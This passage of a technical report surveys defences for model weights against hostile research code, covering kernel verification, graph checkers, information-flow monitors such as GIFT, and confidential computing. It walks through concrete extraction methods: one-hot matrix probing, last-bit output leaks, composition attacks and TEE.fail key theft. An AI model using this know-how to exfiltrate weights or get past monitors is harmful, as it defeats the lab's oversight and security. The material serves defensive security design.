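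The language lacks some features that make training kernels fast, such as 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so researchers are unlikely to switch to it. A lab could apply the same idea to Triton by accepting only kernels that index named tensors and rejecting any that compute addresses themselves.

### Proving that a kernel stays within bounds

Before a kernel runs, KernelArmor tries to prove that it never reads or writes outside its tensors, so the kernel needs no extra instructions. KernelArmor also checks that threads don't interfere with one another's data. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, annotates the source code with conditions such as how long each buffer must be and which parts each thread may use. VerCors, a conventional verification program, then tries to prove that the kernel is safe if these conditions hold. The language model can revise its annotations when a proof fails, but a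 separate check confirms that it hasn't changed the code.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran KernelArmor on 740 implementations containing 1,370 kernels. It proved 11.4% of them safe, reported a possible bug in 78.6% and couldn't decide about the rest. More than half of the reports were about integer overflows, many of which would occur only with enormous tensors, so the 78.6% figure sounds worse than it is. KernelArmor verified 25 of 28 production-grade implementations, but only 48 of 648 generated ones from the KernelBench benchmark.

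Most existing research kernels would therefore fail at first. The researchers also tested what happens when an AI agent knows about the requirement while writing the kernel. Claude Opus 4.8 optimized kernels for 11 tasks, with seven runs per task in which it could keep any correct kernel and seven in which it could keep only verified ones. All 77 runs under the stricter rule ended with a verified kernel, and these kernels were on average 99% as fast as those from the other runs.

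Verified kernels were about 10% slower on two of the tasks, a loss that isn't visible in the average. In 13 of the 77 runs, KernelArmor also rejected a kernel that was more than 1% faster than the final one. The median check took 12 minutes, and the median run spent almost an hour and a half on checks. This delay is acceptable for a kernel that will run for weeks, but frustrating for a researcher who wants to try ten small changes in an afternoon.

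KernelArmor is designed to find mistakes, and using it against an attacker would require more care. Its proofs assume that the annotations' conditions hold and that NVIDIA's libraries work correctly. If an annotation requires a buffer to have at least a million elements, the weight process has to check this at every launch. The trusted computing base would also grow to include VerCors, the roughly 20,000 lines of modifications Chatterjee and colleagues made to it, and the compiler.

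### Hardware checks and scattered weights

Future GPUs could check memory accesses in hardware. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, proposes a table with the start and size of each memory allocation, plus a small cache to speed up lookups. The compiler adds instructions that look up an allocation's limits and compare addresses with them. In simulations, this slowed programs by 2.3% on average. A version that uses memory tagging instead slowed them by 2.2% and needs no recompilation. In memory tagging, a pointer carries a short tag that must match the tag of the memory it refers to.

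The 28 kernels used to simulate GPUArmor came from scientific computing, graphics and 5G decoding, so its overhead could be different for language models. More importantly, the design targets accidental errors. A hostile kernel could make up an address inside the weights, and looking up that address in the table would probably return the weights' own limits and allow the access. An attacker who controls a pointer's bits may also be able to forge or guess its tag. The table lists allocations rather than individual tensors, and PyTorch often puts many tensors in one allocation. GPUArmor could catch many of researchers' mistakes with little overhead, but Guardian's method of forcing every address into a partition is better suited to containing hostile code.

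Jain and colleagues' CloakLM system leaves the weights readable but scatters them across physical memory. Normally more than 90% of neighbouring virtual pages are also neighbours in physical memory, and CloakLM reduces this to under 3%. The researchers then could not reconstruct even 64 MB of a model from a memory dump in the time that had previously been enough for 11 GB. Each reshuffle takes 1.5 to 3 seconds, and they measured no slowdown in inference between reshuffles.

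This helps against someone who copies raw memory from outside the serving software, but it does little against a researcher's kernel, which uses virtual addresses. CloakLM also shuffles the order of the layers at those addresses, but each tensor stays in one piece there and the kernel can still read it. Jain and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious kernels from their threat model. CloakLM probably wouldn't stop GPUBreach for long either, because an attacker who can read all of GPU memory can also read the page tables and use them to reassemble each tensor.

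### Signing every kernel

Control SI-7(15) of the SL5 draft standard requires the GPU itself to verify signatures on firmware and on "operator binaries", the compiled kernels for individual operations. An attacker who takes over the host then can't run a new kernel without getting it approved or stealing the signing key.

Current GPUs don't fully support the draft's design, in which the GPU enforces code verification independently. According to Thiergart and colleagues, code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation still depends on protected hardware in the host's CPU.

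Signing also fits poorly with Triton, which compiles a kernel when a program first calls it and produces separate binaries for different data types and block sizes. One experiment can easily produce dozens of binaries, too many for a reviewer to check by hand. It would be more practical for a service inside the weight boundary to compile the researcher's source code, add bounds checks and sign the result automatically.

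A signature shows only that a person or program approved the code, so its value depends on what the approval process checked. Thiergart and colleagues also require protection against sequences of individually approved operations that together leak data.

### Kernels that need the weights

Many interesting kernels, such as those that multiply matrices faster or compress weights in a new way, need to read the weights. Bounds checks and memory-safety proofs don't stop such a kernel from copying the weights it is given.

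Suppose a kernel multiplies the activations of 16,384 tokens by a weight matrix with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns. Its output has exactly as many elements as the matrix, so a malicious version can instead copy weight *i* to output element *i*. It reads only inside the weight tensor and writes only inside the output tensor, and no two threads touch the same element. Guardian would let it run, and KernelArmor could correctly prove it safe. The stolen weights would then be in a tensor that the rest of the system treats as activations, but they would still have to get past any limits on data leaving the weight boundary.

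To rule this out, a lab has to check what the kernel computes, most simply by comparing its output with a trusted kernel's on test inputs. This usually reveals honest mistakes, but an attacker can write a kernel that behaves correctly until its input contains a particular pattern. A proof that two kernels compute the same function covers all inputs. Chatterjee and colleagues mention early work of this kind, including AI-written kernels for 100 benchmark tasks in a language designed for proofs of equivalence, but KernelArmor doesn't provide such proofs.

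Rounding differences allow a smaller leak. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from the trusted version, so their results differ slightly, and tests normally allow for this. A malicious kernel could do the right computation and then replace the last bit of each output with a bit of the weights. With 16,384 × 16,384 outputs, that would hide about 34 MB of weights per run. Requiring outputs to match the trusted kernel's bit for bit would prevent this, but it would also reject many legitimate kernels that are faster because they reorder the arithmetic.

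## Compiled computation graphs as the interface to the weights

Most experiments don't need a hand-written kernel. They combine standard operations, such as matrix multiplication and addition, in a new way. For these, research code outside the weight boundary could send the weight process a compiled graph, a fixed list of tensor operations that can run without the Python code that produced it:

1. Outside the boundary, Python runs the model's code once on placeholders, which have a shape and a number format but no values, and records each operation.
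2. It sends the recorded graph to the weight process.
3. The weight process checks the graph and compiles it for its GPUs.
4. It replaces the placeholders with the real weights and runs the graph on a batch of data.
5. It returns permitted outputs, such as the loss, and keeps everything else, including the updated weights.

The researcher's Python code and the packages it imports never share a process with the weights. The process that holds the weights can also examine the whole computation before running any of it, which it couldn't do if PyTorch sent one operation at a time.

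### Tracing a model in JAX and PyTorch

JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, already compiles functions by recording them this way, which is called tracing. To trace a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix and replaces negative results with zero, JAX calls the layer's Python function with placeholders for the inputs and weights. Each operation adds a line to the graph instead of computing anything. The finished graph has two inputs, a matrix multiplication, a comparison with zero and one output.

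JAX can also work out the backward pass and add the optimizer's update, so one graph can describe a whole training step, the function f(θ, s, d) → (θ′, s′) from the start of this report.

JAX writes the graph in StableHLO, a set of standard tensor operations. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* describes it as a layer between frameworks, such as JAX, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and compilers. According to Google's *Accelerate JAX models on Intel GPUs via PJRT* (2023), JAX passes the StableHLO to PJRT, a hardware-independent interface, and the XLA compiler turns it into machine code. The weight boundary fits best just before XLA, because a checker can look up what each StableHLO operation does, whereas machine code is much harder to analyse.

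PyTorch's equivalent, torch.export, records a graph of PyTorch tensor operations, turns the model's weights into named inputs and stores their values separately. A researcher can trace with fake tensors, which have shapes but no data, so even a computer with little memory can export the 1 TB model. The weight process then matches the names to its own weights. It should accept graphs only in a plain data format, because loading a file saved with pickle, Python's usual way to save objects, can run code.

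Tracing fails on some Python code, such as `if loss > 3:`, because the loss has no value yet. PyTorch's more widely used torch.compile splits the graph at such a line and returns to Python with real values, which would take those values across the boundary. torch.export reports an error instead, so the researcher has to put the choice into the graph as a conditional operation, or return the loss and make the choice outside. For example, a loop that lowers the learning rate when gradients grow could compute the gradients' overall size inside the graph and return only that number. JAX users already write code in this style, but many PyTorch projects would need changes. torch.export is also mainly a tool for deploying finished models, so capturing a full training step takes extra work.

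### Pathways and the IFRT proxy

Google already runs JAX programs on different machines from the ones that hold the model. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which one Python program directs thousands of TPUs, Google's AI chips. The program registers its functions with a central manager, and servers near the TPUs compile them. The program refers to data in the TPUs' memory through opaque handles, which identify an array without containing its values. The compiled functions usually have known array shapes, bounded loops and few conditionals, which lets Pathways estimate their memory and time needs in advance and also makes a graph easier to check.

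According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud*, Google uses Pathways internally to train large models like Gemini. In the customer version, JAX sends requests through the IFRT (Interim Framework Runtime) proxy, which consists of a client and a server. The client runs alongside the user's code, and the server passes requests on to the rest of Pathways. Both need only CPUs, while separate worker processes use the TPUs. Google Cloud's *Run an interactive workload with Pathways* gives the example of a notebook on a separate virtual machine.

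Pathways is good evidence that a Python program can direct large training runs without running on the accelerators' host machines. Barham and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 512 TPU cores with both Pathways and ordinary JAX, and it processed 84,800 tokens a second in each case.

However, Google built Pathways for scale, and it doesn't keep weights secret from the Python program. Workers send data back over the proxy, so a program with a handle to the weights can normally fetch their values. Google Cloud's *Port JAX workloads to Pathways* describes two more routes to the weights. Workers can save checkpoints directly to cloud storage when the program requests it, and colocated Python runs the user's code on the accelerator machines.

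A lab would have to remove or restrict all three. Losing colocated Python could slow some jobs, because Google Cloud strongly recommends it for loading data at large scale. Loading text is less of a problem than loading images or video, since the training batch in the running example is only 16 MB.

### The cost of each crossing

Suppose a model performs 5,000 operations per step, and the Python program waits 50 microseconds for each round trip across the boundary. The program waits 250 milliseconds per step if it sends each operation separately, but only 50 microseconds if it sends one request to run a graph containing all of them.

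| Step | Added by 5,000 separate requests | Added by one graph request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding step of 20 ms, which produces one token per user | 1,250% | 0.25% |
| Training step of 10 s | 2.5% | 0.0005% |

With separate requests, each user would get 3.7 tokens a second instead of 50. The training job would hardly slow down.

As with CUDA forwarding, a program can avoid some of this delay by not waiting for each reply. In Barham and colleagues' tests, Pathways was much slower than ordinary JAX when the program sent tiny computations one at a time, mostly because the program waited for each result's handle before sending the next one. With 128 of these computations compiled into one function, Pathways matched JAX on up to about 1,000 TPU cores.

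They also found that each computation had to last at least 2.3 milliseconds on 128 TPUs, and 35 milliseconds on 2,048, to hide the overhead completely. If GPUs behave similarly, a 20-millisecond decoding step on the example's 16 GPUs is long enough. A graph can also contain a loop that generates several tokens per request.

For training, security is a better reason to use whole graphs than speed. A program that sends operations one at a time can use each result to choose the next, and the weight process never receives the full plan. With a graph, the program must specify every operation in advance, and the intermediate results stay inside the weight process.

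### What a graph checker has to refuse or limit

The checker can start from a list of allowed operations, but several features of graphs need particular care:

- **Custom calls.** A custom call names an operation that isn't part of StableHLO. OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* explains that XLA then runs external code registered under that name. A graph could use this to reach any registered function, including one that writes files. The checker can't simply refuse all custom calls, because JAX uses some for ordinary purposes, such as marking how to split a tensor between GPUs. It needs a short list of permitted names. Researchers' own GPU kernels also enter graphs as custom calls, and they need the separate checks described in the previous section.
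- **Host callbacks.** These send values from the accelerator to a Python function on the host while a graph is running. The documentation for JAX's older callback module covers printing values and calling arbitrary Python functions. If the function runs inside the boundary, the researcher's Python is back next to the weights. If it runs outside, the callback exports values that the output check never sees. The checker should refuse callbacks, along with StableHLO's operations for sending data to the host.
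- **Unbounded loops.** A loop that never ends ties up the GPUs. A loop can also leak information through its running time, for example by repeating as many times as the value of a chosen weight. Requiring a fixed number of repetitions prevents both problems.
- **Output shapes.** The checker should add up the sizes of all outputs before the graph runs. If an output's size depends on the data, the size itself can reveal a value. The weight process can pad such outputs to their maximum size. XLA already pads some tensors of varying size internally, according to *Weekly Project News*, although this can make the compiled code less efficient.
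- **Aliasing.** Two tensors alias each other when they share memory. Training needs some aliasing, because the example's GPUs don't have room for a second copy of the weights, so the new weights have to overwrite the old ones. But if an output that the researcher can read shares memory with a weight, reading the output gives away the weight. The checker should let updated weights share memory only with the weights they replace.

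Web browsers already accept computation graphs from untrusted web pages. W3C's *Web Neural Network API* (WebNN) lets a page describe a neural network that the browser compiles and runs. The browser works out every tensor's shape when it compiles the graph and checks the actual data against those shapes when it runs the graph. It also copies or transfers the page's data buffers so that the page can't change a weight during a computation and break the compiler's assumptions. Pages can't supply their own GPU programs, and WebNN's operators don't include loops or custom calls.

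Chrome passes these graphs between processes as a typed list, with more than 50 kinds of operation. As *ipc design* describes, each kind has its own fixed fields, so automatically generated code can validate a message's structure. A weight process could copy this approach.

WebNN is too limited for most training research, though, because it covers only inference and has no operations for exchanging data between GPUs. It protects the browser from the page but doesn't hide weights from the page, which normally supplies them.

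### Flaws in graph checkers and compilers

Flaws in Chrome also show how hard it is to process hostile graphs safely. Red Hat's *Bug 2446846 (CVE-2026-3913)* (2026) records a critical flaw from March 2026 in WebML, the part of Chrome that implements WebNN. A malicious page could make WebML write past the end of a block of memory. Google's notes for a later update, which FreeBSD reproduces, list at least four more memory flaws in WebML, two of them critical. Rapid7's *Google Chrome Vulnerability* (2026) reports that one of the four let a page run arbitrary code.

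Averlon's *CVE-2026-11063* describes a case closer to a weight boundary. Chrome on Windows didn't properly validate WebNN input, which might have let an attacker who had already taken over a sandboxed renderer escape the sandbox. An attacker who controls research code would be in the same position, since they could bypass JAX or PyTorch and send any bytes to the weight process.

The known flaws in XLA are milder. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-55559* describes one in which XLA calculated a negative size for the output of a convolution, a common image-processing operation, and crashed during compilation. Red Hat says the flaw couldn't be used to expose data or run code. The flaw is still a reason for the checker to calculate output sizes itself instead of relying on the compiler. *Weekly Project News* mentions a report of XLA generating a GPU kernel with invalid arguments, which stopped the program with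 an error.

This short record may only mean that few people have attacked XLA, since most people who send it a graph already control the process it runs in and gain little by breaking it. XLA also generates machine code with LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit whose developers don't treat every memory error as a security problem. For example, Docker's *CVE-2026-13574* describes a reported memory error in how LLVM handles its own file format. It's unclear whether the flaw is real, but LLVM's developers consider the reported behaviour outside their security scope. A state attacker would have good reason to look for flaws that these projects have never tried to rule out.

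The weight process can reduce the risk by running the compiler in a separate sandbox. Compilation needs only the weights' shapes, so the sandbox doesn't have to contain any weights, and an attacker who takes it over can't read them there. But that attacker can still change the compiled program, which the weight process will run with access to the real weights. The compiler therefore stays in the trusted computing base unless something checks its output.

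### Valid graphs that return the weights

Even with a perfect checker and compiler, a graph can follow every rule above and still return the weights. The simplest example is the identity function, which takes a weight matrix and returns it unchanged. A checker can refuse any graph that connects a weight directly to an output, but a graph can also return the weights less obviously, through multiplication.

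Take this 3 by 3 weight matrix:

```
      2  -1   4
W  =  0   3   5
      7   1  -2
```

The attacker sends a graph that multiplies W by an input vector and returns the result, as an ordinary layer does. The inputs are one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros:

- The input (1, 0, 0) gives (2, 0, 7), the first column of W.
- The input (0, 1, 0) gives (−1, 3, 1), the second column.
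- The input (0, 0, 1) gives (4, 5, −2), the third column.

After three calls, the attacker has all nine weights. A larger matrix takes one call per column, or a single call with all the vectors in one batch.

Refusing one-hot inputs doesn't help. The attacker could send (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) instead, and get back (1, 3, 8), (3, 8, −1) and (6, 5, 5), each the sum of two columns. Adding the first and third results, subtracting the second and halving the answer gives (2, 0, 7), which is the first column. As with the earlier kernel that reads activations, any linearly independent inputs are enough, and they could look ordinary.

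Smaller outputs only slow the attacker down. A graph could multiply again by a one-hot vector on the left to pick out a single weight, then return it as the loss. Even if the weight process returned only yes or no, the attacker could ask whether a weight is above some threshold and halve the range of possible values each time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so eight answers would identify it.

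No list of forbidden operations can stop this, because matrix multiplication is also the model's main operation. The checker can't require outputs to be independent of the weights either, since a loss that didn't depend on the weights would be useless.

The weights are much safer if the attacker can't choose the graph. In ordinary serving, a user supplies tokens and gets tokens back, and can't feed a one-hot vector directly into a middle layer. Researchers need to choose graphs, so a lab also has to limit the total volume of outputs.

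### Composition attacks

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft covers a related threat, the composition attack, in which an attacker combines individually authorized operations to extract data. The attacker in the draft is a compromised host that sends operations to an accelerator.

Suppose a lab has approved one operation that turns tokens into vectors by looking up rows in a table, and another that copies final results to the host. A compromised host could point the lookup at a secret weight matrix instead of the token table, then copy out the rows. Both operations would work exactly as approved. The one-hot attack also relies on composition, because each call reveals one column and the attacker puts the columns together.

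Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible defenses. With task sequence verification, the accelerator's firmware runs operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, a lab could allow only fused kernels, which combine several operations into one GPU program, and first verify that these kernels don't leak data alone or in combination. This approach doesn't require the chip maker's help, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that it could make a lab's software more complicated. Both defenses are integrity checks, and the draft leaves open whether such checks are feasible.

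Both look more practical for serving than for research. A serving system repeats nearly the same sequence of operations for every token, so a lab could approve it once and use it for months. Researchers change the sequence constantly, and each new version needs approval.

Fixing the sequence also isn't enough if the attacker can choose the inputs. If an approved sequence takes any activations and returns a layer's output, the attacker can carry out the one-hot attack by running that sequence many times. The approval process would have to account for what repeated runs reveal, which is much harder than checking one run.

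A compiled graph already provides part of what a fused kernel would. The weight process runs all the operations in the order it checked, and code outside that process never gets a handle to the intermediate results. This protects against an attacker outside the boundary, but not against one who has taken over the host that launches the kernels. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to withstand that second kind of attacker.

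### Tracking data with GIFT

Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data and updates them as a program runs. In principle, it could follow the weights through any sequence of operations and block outputs with the wrong label. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) uses it to stop one user's data from reaching another user of the same model.

They first demonstrated a composition attack on vLLM. They used a known flaw to replace the function that finds each request's stored intermediate results with one that always returned the first user's. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves, the model greeted both as Alice. The GPU ran only its normal kernels, but with the wrong memory addresses.

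GIFT prevents this by moving control of the GPUs from vLLM to a small program called the monitor, which runs in its own virtual machine:

1. At start-up, the monitor loads the weights, labels them as parameters and registers the GPU kernels that the model needs.
2. vLLM schedules users' requests but sees their tokens only in encrypted form. To run a kernel, it sends the monitor a request.
3. The monitor refuses unregistered kernels. For the others, it applies a prepared rule that describes how data flows through the kernel. If the kernel would mix two users' data, or if two tensors overlap in memory when they shouldn't, the monitor rejects the request.
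4. Otherwise, the monitor launches the kernel and labels its outputs with the user's identity.
5. Before any result leaves, the monitor encrypts it with that user's key.

The rules require little computation because they label whole rows or blocks instead of individual numbers. For a kernel that adds a bias vector of weights to each row of a matrix with 64 rows and 16,384 columns, Shi and colleagues' formulas give about 7.3 million operations to track every instruction for every number, compared with 129 for GIFT's rule. The CPU applies the rules while the GPU is still running earlier kernels. On a server with A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced vLLM's throughput by at most 4.1%. A version that uses confidential computing reduced throughput by up to 10.7%.

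Each kernel launch crosses between virtual machines, but the redirection itself adds less than 0.5% overhead because the two sides communicate through shared memory on one computer. Keeping the research code on the same physical machine as the weights would therefore avoid the 50-microsecond delay in the earlier calculation, but it would give up the protection of a separate host.

The monitor has 5,600 lines of Rust and accepts 32 kinds of request, so it is a useful model for a weight process. But the trusted computing base is much larger. In the confidential-computing version, it includes about a million lines of Linux, 1.4 million lines of NVIDIA's driver and a CUDA library of unknown size. Shi and colleagues argue that CUDA is relatively safe because it has had no publicly reported flaws in ten years. This seems too optimistic, given the regular batches of flaws in NVIDIA's driver.

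GIFT doesn't keep the weights secret, because its rules label anything computed from weights and a user's data as that user's. Suppose an attacker has a user account, controls vLLM and manages to place the one-hot vector (1, 0, 0) in memory labelled as their own. Multiplying W by this vector gives the first column of W, (2, 0, 7), which also gets the attacker's label. The monitor then encrypts the column with the attacker's key and sends it to them.

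A lab could use stricter rules, under which everything computed from weights would keep a "weight" label and only a few reviewed operations, such as choosing the next token or averaging the loss over a batch, could remove it. The monitor would then block the one-hot attack on a middle layer, however many approved operations the attacker combined.

The lab would need more rules than GIFT has, because XLA can generate new kernels for every graph. Shi and colleagues wrote rules, partly by hand, for 29 families of kernels used in serving. It might be easier to label the StableHLO graph before compilation, with one rule for each standard operation. The lab would then not have to analyse each generated kernel, but it would have to trust XLA to compile the graph correctly, and would still need separate rules for custom calls.

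Untrusted code could still leak weights through the reviewed operations. A loss function could return the same chosen weight every time, and averaging those identical values would leave it unchanged. A lab can approve the loss functions too, but it is safest to assume that every byte the weight process returns could contain a byte of the weights.

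## A separate process or machine for decrypting and holding weights

The graph checker and the output limits run inside the weight process. They don't protect the weights if an attacker can read that process's memory from outside or get the decryption key. Where the process runs and how it receives the key therefore matter as much as which requests it accepts.

### From boot to erasure

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, describes a design for serving a model with confidential computing. It covers inference only and leaves training out of scope. Applied to a weight process, the design has six stages:

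1. **Boot.** Each stage of start-up computes a hash of the next one before running it, and the hardware records the hashes. These are the machine's measurements, and changing one byte of the code changes them.
2. **Attest.** The weight process creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the public key.
3. **Receive the key.** A key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it back. Only the weight process can decrypt the reply, so the reply can safely pass through an untrusted host.
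4. **Decrypt.** The weight process fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them in protected memory.
5. **Serve.** It runs the requests it accepts and returns the permitted outputs.
6. **Erase.** It overwrites the weights and keys, and the GPUs' memory, before another job can use the machine.

An ordinary program on the host starts the weight process and carries its traffic through one fixed channel. This helper never handles plaintext weights, but a malicious host can use it to attack the weight process by sending malformed replies when that process looks up an address or opens a connection to the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count bugs in the code that parses these replies among the main risks.

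The program's code isn't secret, so it can't contain keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load many models and rarely changes. This would also help research, because if experiments arrive as compiled graphs, the weight process's code and measurements stay the same between experiments, and nobody has to approve a new version every day.

Attestation shows which program is running but doesn't show whether that program is safe. An attacker who compromises the build machine can insert a backdoor before anyone records the approved measurements. One defense is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical files.

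### Where the key service runs

A cloud provider's key service is the easiest to set up. But an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the weight process. A lab can avoid this by running a key service on its own machine, but it then has to write the attestation checks itself, and a mistake in them could let a malicious program pass.

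The third option is to put the key service in protected memory alongside the weight process. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 security levels as effectively requiring this. This is awkward because some current systems give protected programs no persistent storage, so the keys would last only as long as the service kept running.

The approved list also needs upkeep. If a lab finds a flaw in an old version of the weight process but leaves its measurements on the list, an attacker can start the old version, let it obtain the key with a genuine attestation, and then exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a weight process needs to start.

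### Four places to run the weight process

A lab can separate the weight process from research code without the special hardware that attestation needs. The simplest way is to run them as separate processes on one host, under different user accounts. The host must also prevent research code from attaching a debugger to the weight process or opening the GPU's device files. A compromised library, such as one that draws progress bars, then can't copy the weights through ordinary Python code. It would need an exploit, though a single flaw in the host kernel is enough for one.

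A separate virtual machine replaces that shared kernel with a smaller shared layer. The lab passes the GPUs through to the virtual machine that holds the weight process and runs the research code in another one. PwnEscape, the flaw in the host's networking code, shows that a single bug can still let code cross this boundary.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor prevents the hypervisor and host kernel from accessing the virtual machine's memory. If its GPU also runs in confidential mode, an attacker who takes over the host still shouldn't be able to read the weights. A separate physical host doesn't protect the weights from its own administrator, but it keeps research code off the machine that holds them.

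| Placement | Trusted computing base, besides the weight process, the GPUs and any key service | Shortest route from hostile research code | Can the host's administrator read the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process on the same host | Host kernel, GPU driver, everything running as root | One flaw in the host kernel | Yes |
| Another virtual machine | Host kernel and monitor; the guest's kernel and GPU driver | One flaw in KVM or host networking | Yes |
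| Confidential virtual machine and GPU | CPU security hardware and firmware; the guest's kernel and GPU driver | Host takeover, then a flaw or side channel in the CPU's protection | Not by design |
| Separate host | That host's kernel, GPU driver and administrator accounts | A flaw in its network software | Yes |

In all four placements, the research code can also attack the interface it uses to send requests. A bug in the graph checker is equally useful to an attacker wherever the checker runs.

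The last two placements stop different attackers, so a lab can reasonably use both by running a confidential virtual machine on a host that runs no research code. If it can use only one, a separate host protects better against hostile experiments, while confidential mode protects better against a dishonest administrator or a compromised cloud provider. The SL5 draft standard includes both kinds of protection. Its Weight Enclaves are physically separate from the machines that run experiments, and the accelerators inside them must be able to deny access to their own hosts.

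### NVIDIA's confidential mode

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the mode works on two recent generations of NVIDIA data-centre GPU, Hopper (which includes the H100) and its successor, Blackwell. Neither can provide the protection without a host processor that supports confidential virtual machines, through either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV.

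When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver and the GPU agree on a set of keys. The weights then move as follows:

1. The software in the virtual machine encrypts a block of weights and adds a tag that reveals any tampering.
2. It puts the result in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can read.
3. The GPU copies the block from the buffer, checks the tag and decrypts the block into its own protected memory.

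Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a host that replays an old message only causes an error. On Blackwell with a suitable CPU, a directly encrypted connection can replace the bounce buffer. The mode also disables debugging connections and the performance counters that could reveal what the GPU is doing. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, so a key service should refuse any machine that reports running in that mode.

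A hardware firewall inside the GPU blocks the host from accessing the plaintext weights. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) tested this firewall on an H100 by trying to read its control registers from the host about 4.2 million times. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 returned some other value, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most of those registers do.

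Gu and colleagues also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the GPU driver encrypts the contents but leaves much of the accompanying metadata readable and writable. A malicious host could see which stage a command had reached, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The signal that reports the end of memory erasure is also unprotected, so a host could interfere with the last stage of the weight process.

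None of these findings lets the host obtain the weights. But the researchers marked the security of the CUDA route, which carries the model weights, as unknown because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed-source.

The mode also has size limits. On Hopper, one virtual machine can have all eight GPUs in a server, but NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, although release notes from NVIDIA (2025) that same month listed only single-GPU support. The 16 H100s in the running example would need two virtual machines and another encrypted channel between them. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown for inference on Blackwell, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a whole rack for the newer Vera Rubin generation.

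### Python inside the protected machine

Confidential computing isolates the whole virtual machine from the host. NVIDIA advertises that existing programs run in it unchanged, which is convenient but means that the Python process from the start of this report can run there with all its imported packages. The hardware prevents the host from observing the virtual machine, but it doesn't prevent the progress bar inside from copying the weights.

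Attestation doesn't help here either, because if the lab approved an image that contains a poisoned package, the measurements will match the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name PyTorch, TensorFlow and the Linux kernel as software whose flaws would endanger the weights from inside. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes it over gets past the GPU's protection too.

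The lab therefore still has to separate research code from the plaintext weights inside the protected machine, or keep that code out of the machine. GIFT keeps vLLM outside, but its trusted computing base still includes the guest's Linux kernel and GPU driver. NVIDIA's mode removes the host's software from the trusted computing base but doesn't reduce the amount of guest software in it.

### Ascend-CC and an untrusted CPU

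*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) goes further by trusting only the accelerator, and not the host's CPU, operating system, driver or PyTorch. It modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI chip with 32 GB of memory, and requires no new hardware.

The model's owner first encrypts the weights and the compiled operator binaries. The owner also computes an authentication code over the binaries in the order in which the model uses them. This is a short value that nobody can forge without the key. The host then copies the ciphertext to the accelerator and asks it to run the model:

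1. The firmware removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the data and the queue of tasks.
2. It checks that the queued tasks point to the expected binaries in the expected order, and stops if the host has added, removed or swapped any.
3. Only then does it decrypt the weights.
4. After the run, it encrypts the output and gives the host access to that part of memory again.
5. It overwrites the old input with zeros before the next run, and clears the model when the session ends.

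If the host interrupts the first step, the firmware never gets the confirmation it needs to start decrypting. In NVIDIA's design, PyTorch normally runs in the same protected machine as the weights. In Ascend-CC, PyTorch handles only ciphertext and task descriptions, so the design keeps plaintext weights away from PyTorch as well as the host.

The check on tasks would stop a compromised host from inserting an operation that copies the weights out. But as Dhar and colleagues describe it, the check covers each binary's identity, location and place in the order, and doesn't appear to cover the addresses of the tensors the binary reads. A compromised host might therefore be able to carry out the table-lookup attack described earlier without changing the approved order. The firmware would still encrypt the output for the user who sent the data, so the attacker would also need to control a user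 account.

The trusted computing base isn't tiny, because it includes the minimal version of Linux that runs on the accelerator's control processor. Dhar and colleagues also exclude side channels, and they treat the theft of a model through its answers as a separate problem. They tested only inference, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. The trillion-parameter example would need at least 32 of these chips, and the paper doesn't show how to protect a model spread across several.

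Thiergart and colleagues want something close to this for SL5. In their draft, accelerators store keys where the host can't reach them and remove the host's access to memory before decrypting anything. NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation depends on the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop, so labs have to press chip makers for them during the design stage.

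### Physical attacks and forged attestation

The dependence on the CPU became a more serious weakness in October 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on current server processors from both Intel and AMD. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the computer and lets a logic analyser record the traffic. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. They assembled theirs from less than $1,000 of second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

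The processors encrypt this traffic, but deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The researchers exploited this to steal a key that Intel processors use for attestation:

1. They modified the operating system so that the protected program they wanted to watch kept its data in the memory module with the interposer.
2. The program that signs with the key builds a small table of numbers before it starts, and they recorded the ciphertext of every entry.
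3. As the program signed, they matched the ciphertexts it read against that record. This gave them, piece by piece, a secret number used in the signature.
4. From that number and the signature they computed the private key. One signature was enough.

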